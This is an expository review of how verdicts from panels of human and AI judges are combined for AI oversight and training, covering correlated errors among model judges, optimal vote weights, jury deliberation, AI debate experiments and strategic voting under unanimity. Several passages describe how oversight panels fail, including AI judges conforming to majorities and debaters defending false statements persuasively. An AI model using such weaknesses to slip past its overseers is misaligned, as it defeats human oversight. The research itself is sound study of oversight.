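More capable models do not seem to solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave the panel an effective size of 1.4 independent judges. Adding three Google models and five weaker open models raised the effective size to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%, so choosing between the two panels by effective size alone would have meant picking the less accurate one.

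A panel with highly correlated errors can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations of AI judges checked product labels in online shops. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed each judge alone. Judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so a new model family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, however, judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than the rest, so using different developers does not guarantee different mistakes.

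### The best weights for unequal judges

Majority rule gives every judge one vote, which wastes information when some judges are much better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984) consider an example with five independent judges in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Two of the judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best judges alone. If those two decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree, accuracy rises to 92.7%.

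The best weights follow from the same reasoning as the margin formula. If two answers, A and B, start out equally likely, a vote for A from a judge with accuracy p<sub>i</sub> multiplies the odds of A by p<sub>i</sub>/(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the final odds is

the sum of log(p<sub>i</sub>/(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)) over the judges who chose A, minus the same sum over the judges who chose B.

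Suppose independent judges vote between two answers that are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The best weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being correct. With these weights, the answer with the larger total is more likely to be correct, and no rule is right more often than one that always chooses the more probable answer. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that these weights are optimal.

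With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It takes six of the weaker judges to outvote one of the stronger. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero, since their verdict is no better than a coin toss. A judge who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because their verdict is evidence for the opposite answer. A judge's weight doesn't depend on who else is on the panel, so a developer can calculate it once for each judge.

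The formula is sensitive to small differences in accuracy when accuracy is high. A judge with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.9, and one with 99% accuracy has a weight of 4.6. Telling the two judges apart takes a long record, and a judge who has only been lucky so far could outvote several good ones.

These weights also assume that judges' errors are independent. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping judges whose errors are correlated into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as a single judge. Five doctors who learned the same outdated guideline would then count as one judge, however accurate each is on other questions.

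A judge's accuracy can also vary by question. A kidney specialist deserves extra weight on ibuprofen but perhaps not on a rash. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of ten AI judges to predict from a text's length, complexity and topic whether that judge's score would be close to a human expert's. For each new text, their system picks the judges it predicts will be most reliable and weights their scores accordingly. Its scores matched human rankings better than any single judge or fixed panel did. But it was trained on existing scores from human experts, so it can only be as good as those experts.

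### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A developer can measure judges' accuracy on questions with known answers, but judges who do well on those may do badly on the questions oversight is for, whose answers nobody knows. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates accuracy from the disputed verdicts themselves. It starts with a guess at each correct answer, usually based on the vote shares. It then estimates how often each judge gives each verdict when a particular answer is correct. It uses these error rates to reweight the verdicts and improve its guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. NUTMEG works similarly.

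Judges' accuracy can be worked out from their verdicts alone. Suppose three independent judges answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Judges 1 and 2, with accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share (1 + a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>)/2 of questions, where *a* = 2p − 1 for each judge. The agreement rates of the three pairs therefore give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%, then the judges are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time respectively, and the one who agrees most with the others is the most accurate.

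The equations have a second solution, in which the judges are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time. Agreement alone cannot rule it out, so anyone using the method has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. That assumption could be false on the questions that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

Correlated errors do more subtle damage, because the method counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the two weaker judges trained together and make enough of the same mistakes to agree on 70% of questions instead of 54%. Their accuracies have not changed, but the equations now estimate them at 95% and 72%, and the best judge's at 68%. The resulting weights would let one of the weaker judges decide instead of the best one.

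Kohli's AI judges had highly correlated errors, and the method did not help them much. On the main set of questions it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. Even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%. Hossain and colleagues tried rules that discount agreement among judges with similar errors, and found none that consistently beat a simple majority. They also trained a system to choose the best rule for each dataset, and it chose simple majority on all eight collections of factual questions they tried.

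Equal weights are a sensible default for a small oversight panel. Unequal weights are worth using when a developer has test questions that closely resemble the disputed ones and the judges' scores on them differ widely.

### Using the judges' own confidence

Judges can also state how sure they are. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends the result on optimal weights from votes to other inputs, including stated degrees of belief. If a judge says 80%, and is right 80% of the time when they say so, their verdict deserves the same weight as one from a judge with a steady accuracy of 80%. Unlike a fixed weight, this lets a doctor admit to being unsure about one drug without losing influence on every other question.

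Stated confidence can substitute for known accuracy only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the judge is right. A doctor who says 99% about everything gets a weight of 4.6 and outvotes three careful colleagues who each say 80%. Developers can correct for this by recording how often each judge is right at each level of confidence on test questions, then using those rates instead of the stated ones. They also need to avoid giving judges a reason to exaggerate, since judges who care about the result may overstate their confidence if they know it brings them more influence.

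Even calibrated judges can mislead a panel if their confidence comes from the same source. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied an AI judge called Jev, which gives only probabilities and writes no explanation. On six of seven sets of graded ratings, Jev's more confident verdicts were somewhat more likely to be right. But on its most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three ordinary chatbot-style judges repeated the mistake, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

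### When there is no fact to find

When doctors differ only over how much caution a stranger deserves, the strongest complaint against majority rule is that it overrules the same people every time. Suppose 60% of doctors want the chatbot to send everyone like the man with the headache to a pharmacist, and 40% do not. If one randomly chosen doctor judged each answer, the minority would get its way on 40% of answers. With a majority vote of five randomly chosen doctors, this would fall to 32%, and with 101 doctors, to about 2%. Larger panels shut out a minority on questions of value through the same arithmetic that makes them more reliable on questions of fact.

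Weighting can make this worse. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate each doctor's accuracy even though there is no accuracy to measure. Doctors in the minority would often disagree with the rest, so the method would rate them as less accurate and reduce their influence further.

Shapley and Grofman defend majority rule by suggesting that, where no answer is correct in itself, the "correct" one can be the answer that a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. The panel then works like an opinion poll, and a larger panel is better because it estimates the population's view more reliably. The mathematics still applies under this definition, but the definition assumes that the majority's view is the one to follow, which is what the minority disputes. The panel must also resemble the right population, and people can disagree about which population that is.

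A better defence of majority rule is that it is fair. When an AI system must choose between two options, someone will be disappointed, but majority rule gives every judge the same influence and favours neither option in advance. A judge who switches sides can also never harm the side they join. Majority rule is the only rule for two options that has these properties and lets a single extra vote break any tie. A rule that protected the minority would have to give some judges more influence than others or make one option harder to choose.

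When judges disagree because a question is ambiguous, jury theorems can still apply once someone has settled what the question means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The appeal to fairness is convincing for a single decision that cannot wait. It is much weaker for training, where the same 40% of doctors may be outvoted on thousands of answers and the chatbot may learn to ignore their views. As Irving and Askell suggested, the chatbot may also have an option that both sides find reasonable, such as telling the man that a pharmacist can check his tablets and leaving the decision to him.

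## Discussion among judges before the verdict

A vote counts only what the judges already think. Suppose two of five doctors call the ibuprofen advice unsafe, one of them because they remember the drug interaction. Majority rule discards that knowledge. If the doctors discuss the case first, the one who remembers the interaction can tell the other three and might persuade them, but they might also talk that doctor out of the objection. Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that discussion tends to reduce the diversity and independence that majority voting relies on, although in small groups it has made individual answers more accurate.

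### How often a jury's majority prevails

Juries offer the longest record of people discussing a disputed question until they agree. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed how each jury had split on its first ballot. The majority on that ballot got its verdict more than 90% of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and called this one of the most robust findings in the field.

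Small majorities are less likely to prevail. Drawing mostly on mock juries of twelve, Devine and colleagues conclude that a jury will probably convict if ten or more members favour conviction at the start, and probably acquit if seven or fewer do. With eight or nine, either verdict is about equally likely. Real juries may lean less towards acquittal. Kalven and Zeisel found that five of ten evenly split juries convicted, and a later study found that 71% of 24 such juries did.

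Kalven and Zeisel concluded that discussion mattered little. But nobody knows which verdicts were right, so juries that reversed their first-ballot majority could have been mostly correcting mistakes or mostly making new ones. Some jurors may also have changed their minds before the first ballot, since 35% of juries in one experiment discussed the evidence at length before voting.

A majority can prevail because it has more arguments or because people dislike standing alone. Devine and colleagues describe evidence for both. In a 1984 experiment, researchers had two members of a mock jury's majority argue for the other side. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the number of people who had originally favoured it. A 1986 study of juries that decided three charges in turn suggests that arguments mattered most on the first charge and faction size mattered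 more on the later ones.

The order of voting also matters. Some evenly split mock juries voted one by one before any discussion. In these juries, a juror who favoured acquittal and voted fourth, after three votes for "guilty", was five times as likely to switch as a similar juror in a simultaneous vote. The earlier voters had given no arguments, so their votes alone must have caused the switch.

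People sometimes go along with a group without agreeing with it. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans asked nearly 3,500 jurors in felony cases what verdict they would have given on their own. More than a third would have decided against their own jury. Only about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict, so most of these dissenters probably gave way.

For *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005), Diamond, Rose and Murphy filmed the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, with a court's permission. Each jury needed six of its eight members to agree. One forewoman disagreed with her jury's verdict but signed a form recording it as unanimous, because "All they need is six of you." On another jury, one member held out for a larger award to an injured plaintiff. She gave in when another juror argued that insurance had already paid the medical bills, a point the jury was legally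 not supposed to consider, and the others applauded. An oversight protocol that recorded only the final verdicts would have treated both juries as unanimous.

### How the voting rule changes the discussion

Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, describes the most elaborate jury simulation of its time, which Hastie, Penrod and Pennington published in 1983 as *Inside the Jury*. The researchers showed a three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial to 828 people from real jury pools, divided into 69 juries of twelve. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defence. The juries could choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and acquittal. To reach a verdict, a third of the juries had to agree unanimously, a third needed ten votes, and a third needed eight.

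Legal experts who reviewed the case considered second-degree murder correct, and 56% of the juries chose it. The voting rule made little difference to that figure, but it may have affected the worst errors. Six of the 46 juries that did not need unanimity convicted the man of first-degree murder, which the experts considered untenable. None of the 23 juries that needed unanimity did. This could be luck, since if six such verdicts were spread at random among all 69 juries, there would be about an 8% chance that none came from a jury that needed unanimity. However, the recordings show that all six juries had seriously misunderstood the judge's instructions and never corrected the mistake, which may explain their verdicts.

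The unanimous juries kept finding errors after one side reached eight votes, the point at which some of the other juries could stop. About 25% of their corrections and 27% of their requests for further instructions came after that point. In over 30% of these juries, the final verdict differed from the one the eight favoured. Members of small factions also spoke more when the jury needed their votes. Moss reports that discussions under majority rule were more combative, perhaps because the larger side didn't need to answer every objection.

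Some juries began with a ballot and then argued for their sides. Others first tried to agree on what had happened and voted late. Hastie and his colleagues preferred the second approach, which was associated with more thorough discussion, and recommended that trial judges tell juries to review the evidence first and avoid early votes. But the juries had chosen their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

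The real juries in Arizona behaved somewhat similarly. In 6 of the 16 juries that ended with dissenters, a juror pointed out within the first ten minutes that they did not need to be unanimous, compared with 6 of the 33 that agreed on everything. These numbers are small, and an early split may have prompted someone to mention the rule. Still, Diamond and colleagues saw some juries openly use the rule to cut off debate. A panel of five doctors that stops talking as soon as three agree could miss the drug interaction.

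### When discussion improved estimates

The strongest evidence for discussion comes from a different kind of task, estimating quantities. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, each person first estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on an answer to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

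The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Crowd averages improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference. The groups also did better than all seven simple methods the researchers simulated for combining members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. When the researchers repeated the experiment, 100 students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached agreement.

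AISI cites this study in its research question about discussion among raters. The advantage of discussion appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups, which matters a great deal for small panels. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten.

The reason is that discussion had two opposite effects. It reduced bias, the error that people tend to make in the same direction, but it pushed different groups further apart. If group answers have a bias of *b* and a variance of *v*, the expected squared error of the average of *m* groups is

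b² + v/m.

Suppose that people underestimate a building's height by 10 metres on average, and that the averages of groups of five have a variance of 100. The expected squared error for one group is 10² + 100 = 200. Averaging more groups reduces the variance but not the bias, so the error can never fall below 100. Now suppose discussion cuts the bias to 6 metres but raises the variance to 164. The error for one group is still 36 + 164 = 200, but averaging four groups reduces it to 36 + 164/4 = 77, which is lower than any number of groups could achieve without discussion.

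Members of the same group also ended up with similar opinions, so asking several of them added little. Averaging the answers of people who had each been in a different discussion reduced the error by another 26% compared with averaging the answers of whole groups. A developer with 25 judges might therefore do better with five separate discussions than with one large one. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where groups can easily tell whether an answer is right and nobody has a reason to vote strategically.

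### Human panels that judged AI debates

Carro and colleagues added discussion among judges to an oversight protocol. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded exploratory research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

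The experiments used 507 people recruited online. Each first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. About half of the people in each experiment started with the true general belief and half with the false one, so the results could show whether debate corrected more people than it misled. Everyone then chose between two specific statements and stated their confidence. Most read a debate, while a comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for only one statement. In the discussion experiment, two to four people then talked in an online chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and each person gave a final verdict without having to agree with the others.

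The figures below are the share of correct verdicts at each stage:

| Procedure | Verdicts | At the start | After the debate or advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, one judge | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
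| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Debate clearly helped single judges, moving 19 of the 92 from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 the other way. Discussion after the debate did not make judges more accurate. Of the 127 people who discussed a debate with others, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 after it, as six corrected themselves and seven abandoned the right answer. Their average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1. The AI adviser also raised confidence, from 57.4 to 73.4, without making people more accurate.

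That rise in confidence could do harm, because confidence after the debate had been a useful sign of who was right. If discussion makes all judges more confident, whether or not they are right, a protocol that weights votes by confidence should use the confidence judges reported before the discussion.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any panel method, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests because no panel actually voted. Using data from three of the experiments, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The individual judges in these groups improved by 13 percentage points after the debate, so most of the groups' 19-point gain came from the debate itself. Across the three experiments, 190 of 324 people, or 59%, were right after the debate. Independent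 judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority of three about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved.

The samples are also small. With 72 groups, the true accuracy of majority voting could plausibly be from about 51% to 73%. Weighting votes by confidence gave the correct verdict in 47 groups, only two more than majority voting. The 62.2% accuracy after discussion is for individual verdicts and the 62.5% for voting is for group verdicts, so the two figures do not show which method is better. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a short discussion did not make judges more accurate once they had read the debate.

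The makeup of a panel mattered far more. After the debate, groups were right 83.3% of the time if most members had started with the true general belief, but 41.7% of the time if most had started with the false one. A majority vote in the latter groups was still worse than a coin toss. The results should also be read with caution because the researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the ten fields checked them.

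### AI judges and conformity

Carro and colleagues also ran tens of thousands of trials with AI judges, using older models that they considered weaker than the debater. These models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers assigned them true or false starting beliefs. Each panel had three or seven judges, split 2–1 or 4–3, with the majority holding either the true or the false belief. The judges read a debate, shared their main points, replied to each other and gave final verdicts. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

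| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges who must agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three uniform judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven uniform judges | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row gives the accuracy of the panel's verdict, and the others give the accuracy of individual judges. Only two of the changes in accuracy during discussion were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: the fall when judges had to agree and the rise in diverse panels of seven.

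Under forced consensus, the number of panels with a correct verdict fell by 19, from 189 to 170 out of 386, but this is partly due to scoring. About 16 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted all of these as wrong. If most of them had leaned towards the right answer, forced consensus mainly produced deadlock rather than agreement on wrong answers. A protocol that can withhold a verdict could easily do so when a panel deadlocks, but it would have more trouble recognising when a panel has agreed on a wrong answer.

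Carro and colleagues attribute much of what happened in the discussions to conformity, the tendency of judges to adopt their panel's majority view. In uniform panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority and 5.1% of those in the majority changed their answer.

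Conformity can leave average accuracy unchanged even when many judges switch. Suppose a panel splits two to one, and the judge in the minority joins the others with probability *c*. If the majority is right, the share of correct verdicts rises by c/3 on average, and if the majority is wrong, it falls by c/3. If majorities are right on a fraction *q* of questions, the overall change is

c(2q − 1)/3.

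In this experiment, the majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half, so *q* was close to one half in the uniform panels and the changes cancelled out. If majorities were right 80% of the time and a quarter of minority judges adopted the majority's view, individual accuracy would rise by five percentage points. Discussion would then seem to help, even though it would not change the majority's verdict on any question.

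Each judge can have good reason to give way. A judge who is right 70% of the time should conclude that two equally accurate judges who both disagree with them are probably right. This causes harm if a developer then counts the three votes as independent. Starting from even odds, the margin formula gives the winning answer a 70% chance of being correct after a 2–1 vote and a 93% chance after a unanimous one. If the third judge switched only because of the other two, the switch adds no new evidence, so the correct figure is still 70%.

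In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference in the panels of three was not statistically significant. Conformity alone would not explain these gaps, because it would affect correct and mistaken minorities equally. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, which would challenge the assumption behind debate that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that models instructed to hold a false belief may have kept to it more firmly.

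Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The researchers also gave the judges in diverse panels different personas, with an assigned religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status, so the benefit could come from the mix of models, the personas or both.

The diverse panels also started with an advantage, because some of their judges did not adopt the false belief they were given. Even in panels of seven where four judges had that instruction, 53.3% of verdicts were correct after the debate. Since correct verdicts outnumbered wrong ones overall, conformity alone would raise accuracy. Mistaken minorities were probably smaller too, which would put more pressure on each member. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, so they cannot say whether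 these judges needed to talk.

### Why the results differ

The studies of estimation and debate conflict less than their main findings suggest. Navajas and colleagues found no advantage for a single discussing group over the average of its members' first estimates, and Carro and colleagues found none for people who had each taken part in a single discussion. The method that worked in Buenos Aires was to pool the results of several separate discussions, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI debates.

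Numerical estimates also leave more room for improvement than debate verdicts do. A group estimating a height can settle on a number that none of its members had proposed, and one group's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Judges of a debate choose between only two answers, so discussion can help only by moving people to the right one.

Whether discussion helps probably depends most on what the judges know before they talk. Someone estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower may remember the height of another building, and the rest of the group can use that fact. Jurors all see the same trial, but because it lasts for hours or days, they remember different parts of it and can correct each other's mistakes. The people who judged the AI debates had all just read the same 600 words or so on a subject that few of them knew, so they had little to tell each other except which side they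 found convincing. If this explanation is right, discussion should help more after long debates that no judge can fully remember, or when judges have different expertise, as a family doctor and a kidney specialist do, but Carro and colleagues didn't test either condition.

Judges who discuss a case also need some way to recognise a right answer. A doctor who mentions a drug interaction can point to a reference book, and if a juror misquotes the judge's instructions, the jury can ask to hear them again. In the debate experiment, participants were told not to look anything up, so an invented claim could look as good as a true one.

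These results suggest some simple precautions. Judges can record a private verdict and their confidence before anyone speaks, which preserves the independent votes if the discussion goes badly. They can then share facts before positions, as Hastie and his colleagues recommended, and vote simultaneously at the end. Seating dissenters together at first may also help. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment with six-person mock juries that began split four to two in a death penalty case. Juries that discussed the case as a whole usually chose death. When the two dissenters first met in a subgroup of three, where they outnumbered the other side, the full jury never chose death and usually failed to agree. However, this arrangement protects a stubborn, mistaken minority as well as a correct one.

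The debate and estimation experiments used only questions with a correct answer. When doctors disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be in advising a stranger with a headache, discussion may show each side what worries the other and lead to advice that both can accept. But if the two cautious doctors on a panel of five give in only because they are tired of arguing, the chatbot will learn from a unanimous verdict that they still reject.

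## Unanimity rules and the option of giving no verdict

Under majority rule, three doctors can outvote two who think the ibuprofen advice is too risky. Requiring all five to agree gives each doctor a veto, but the effect of the veto depends on what happens when they disagree. People often use "requiring unanimity" for two different rules. Under unanimity with a default, disagreement leads to a fixed outcome, usually rejection. Under unanimity with abstention, it leads to no verdict, and the answer gets no training label.

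### The same votes under two rules

Suppose three doctors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so they agree on 37%. When they agree, they are right 34.3/37 = 92.7% of the time. If the protocol gives no verdict when they disagree, the developer gets fairly reliable labels for 37% of the questions and no labels for the other 63%.

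Suppose that half of the chatbot's answers are safe, and that the developer rejects every answer that the three doctors do not unanimously call safe. The approvals are still right 92.7% of the time. But because one doctor's objection is enough to reject an answer, the panel rejects 65.7% of the safe answers, and about 40% of the answers it rejects are safe. Across approvals and rejections, the panel is right 65.8% of the time, less often than one doctor working alone. If 90% of the chatbot's answers were safe, 86% of the rejected answers would be safe.

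Rejecting answers by default makes sense when approving a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But these rejections are precautions, so a developer who trains on them as if each one meant "unsafe" will teach the chatbot that a lot of sound advice is dangerous.

Larger panels make unanimous verdicts more reliable but much rarer. Five such doctors would agree on 17% of questions and be right on 98.6% of those, while eleven would agree on only 2%. Judges who make the same mistakes agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right. The nine AI judges that Kohli tested were wrong on about one in eleven of their unanimous verdicts.

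The EU's AI Act sets a unanimity rule, with inaction as the default, for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it. If two checkers would each wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm 9% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because both were looking at the same blurred photograph, both would confirm about 15%.

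The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can also do without the second person where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Under the original Act, the rule applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for the systems it covers, to December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on whether that proposal became law.

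### When judges vote strategically

All these figures assume that judges vote for what they personally believe. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors who want the right verdict may have reason to vote against their own belief, and that unanimity can then convict more innocent defendants than majority rule does. In their model, the jury acquits unless every juror votes to convict. An oversight panel that approves an answer only if every judge calls it safe works the same way, so it could approve more unsafe answers than a panel using majority rule.

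Suppose five doctors, each right 70% of the time, vote without talking to each other. Safe and unsafe advice are equally common, and the doctors consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad. One of them thinks the ibuprofen advice is unsafe. If any colleague votes "unsafe", the panel will reject the advice whatever this doctor does. The doctor's vote decides the outcome only if the other four all vote "safe", and in that case the doctor is called the pivotal judge.

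The doubting doctor's vote matters only if the other four vote "safe". If those four vote honestly, four doctors have judged the advice safe and one has judged it unsafe, so by the margin formula the advice is 92.7% likely to be safe. The doubting doctor should therefore vote "safe", because the doubt is probably mistaken whenever the vote matters.

The other doctors can reason in the same way, so honest voting is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Nor can all five always vote "safe", because their votes would then carry no information, and a doubting doctor would do better to follow their own judgement. The equilibrium lies in between. Doctors who think the advice is safe vote "safe", and those who think it is unsafe vote "safe" with a probability *s* that leaves them indifferent between the two votes. With *n* doctors,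 that happens when

((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))<sup>n − 1</sup> = 0.7 / 0.3.

The top of the fraction on the left is the chance that a colleague votes "safe" when the advice is safe, and the bottom is the same chance when it is unsafe. The left side therefore measures how strongly the colleagues' "safe" votes support the advice, and the right side how strongly the doctor's own doubt counts against it. With five doctors, *s* is about 58%. The resulting error rates are as follows:

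| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe advice approved, 5 doctors | Safe advice rejected, 5 doctors | Unsafe advice approved, 11 doctors | Safe advice rejected, 11 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 16.3% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.2% | 83.2% | below 0.1% | 98.0% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 17.8% | 48.8% | 20.5% | 47.8% |

When doctors vote strategically, unanimity does worse than majority rule on both kinds of error. As more doctors join the panel, the share of unsafe advice it approves under unanimity rises toward 23%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that errors disappear as the jury grows under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity.

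The argument weakens if judges fear one mistake much more than the other. Doctors who would approve advice only if they were at least 95% sure it was safe have no reason to abandon their doubts in a panel of five, because a lone doubter with the pivotal vote would conclude that the advice was only 92.7% likely to be safe. In a panel of eleven, that figure would rise to 99.95%, and the doubter would again have reason to approve the advice.

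Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They told groups of three or six people that a hidden jar held either seven red balls and three blue ones or the reverse, with one jar standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each person privately saw one ball from the jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Under unanimity, about a third to a half of those whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict anyway. Individuals behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory does not predict.

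Both findings can hold because a single vote to acquit blocks a conviction. In groups of six, the theory predicts that 65% of people with an "innocent" ball will vote to convict, which would convict 19% of innocent defendants. If only half of them do, the figure falls to about 8%. Some people do vote strategically, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer described, but unanimity does worse than majority rule only if voters follow that strategy very closely.

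*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* also found, in paired experiments, significant differences in behaviour between people voting one after another and people voting at the same time. In theory, jurors should behave the same way under both procedures.

### How mistrials and discussion change the result

Coughlan (2000) pointed out in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that the model also leaves out two features of real trials. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually leads to a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict and allows the prosecution to try again. This is unanimity with abstention, whereas Feddersen and Pesendorfer modelled unanimity with acquittal as the default.

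Allowing the panel to end without a verdict means that the vote of the doctor who thinks the ibuprofen advice is unsafe now matters in two situations. If the other four all vote "safe", voting "unsafe" replaces an approval with no verdict. If the other four all vote "unsafe", voting "safe" replaces a rejection, which is very probably correct, with no verdict. The second situation is more likely, since a doctor who thinks the advice is unsafe should expect colleagues to think so too. In this example, honest voting is an equilibrium regardless of how much the doctors mind ending without a verdict.

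Discussion can have the same effect. If the doctors honestly tell each other what they think before the vote, everyone knows how the panel divides, and a doctor learns nothing more from imagining that their vote is pivotal. Coughlan analysed mistrials and communication separately and found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium in each case. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

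Judges can't be assumed to discuss a case honestly. A doctor who fears unsafe advice much more than the others do has a reason to exaggerate, because one firm objection may change several votes. Feddersen has also maintained that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

The easiest way to discourage strategic voting on an oversight panel is probably to ask judges what they believe without telling them how the developer will combine their answers. Judges who do not know the rule cannot work out when their vote is pivotal. Paid raters who never learn what happened to an answer may not think strategically even if they know the rule, although nobody seems to have tested this.

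### How often juries fail to agree

American juries show how often a panel leaves a case undecided when its members have to agree and are allowed to end without a verdict. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) used records from 30 state courts and found that an average of 6.2% of felony juries hung, or failed to agree. The rate ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles County. In federal criminal trials it averaged 2.5% between 1980 and 1997.

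The variation arises partly because some courts count a jury as hung if it deadlocks on any charge, while others do so only if it reaches no verdict at all. The researchers also studied 382 felony trials in four cities and counties. In those trials, 46 juries hung on at least one charge, and 27 of them hung on every charge.

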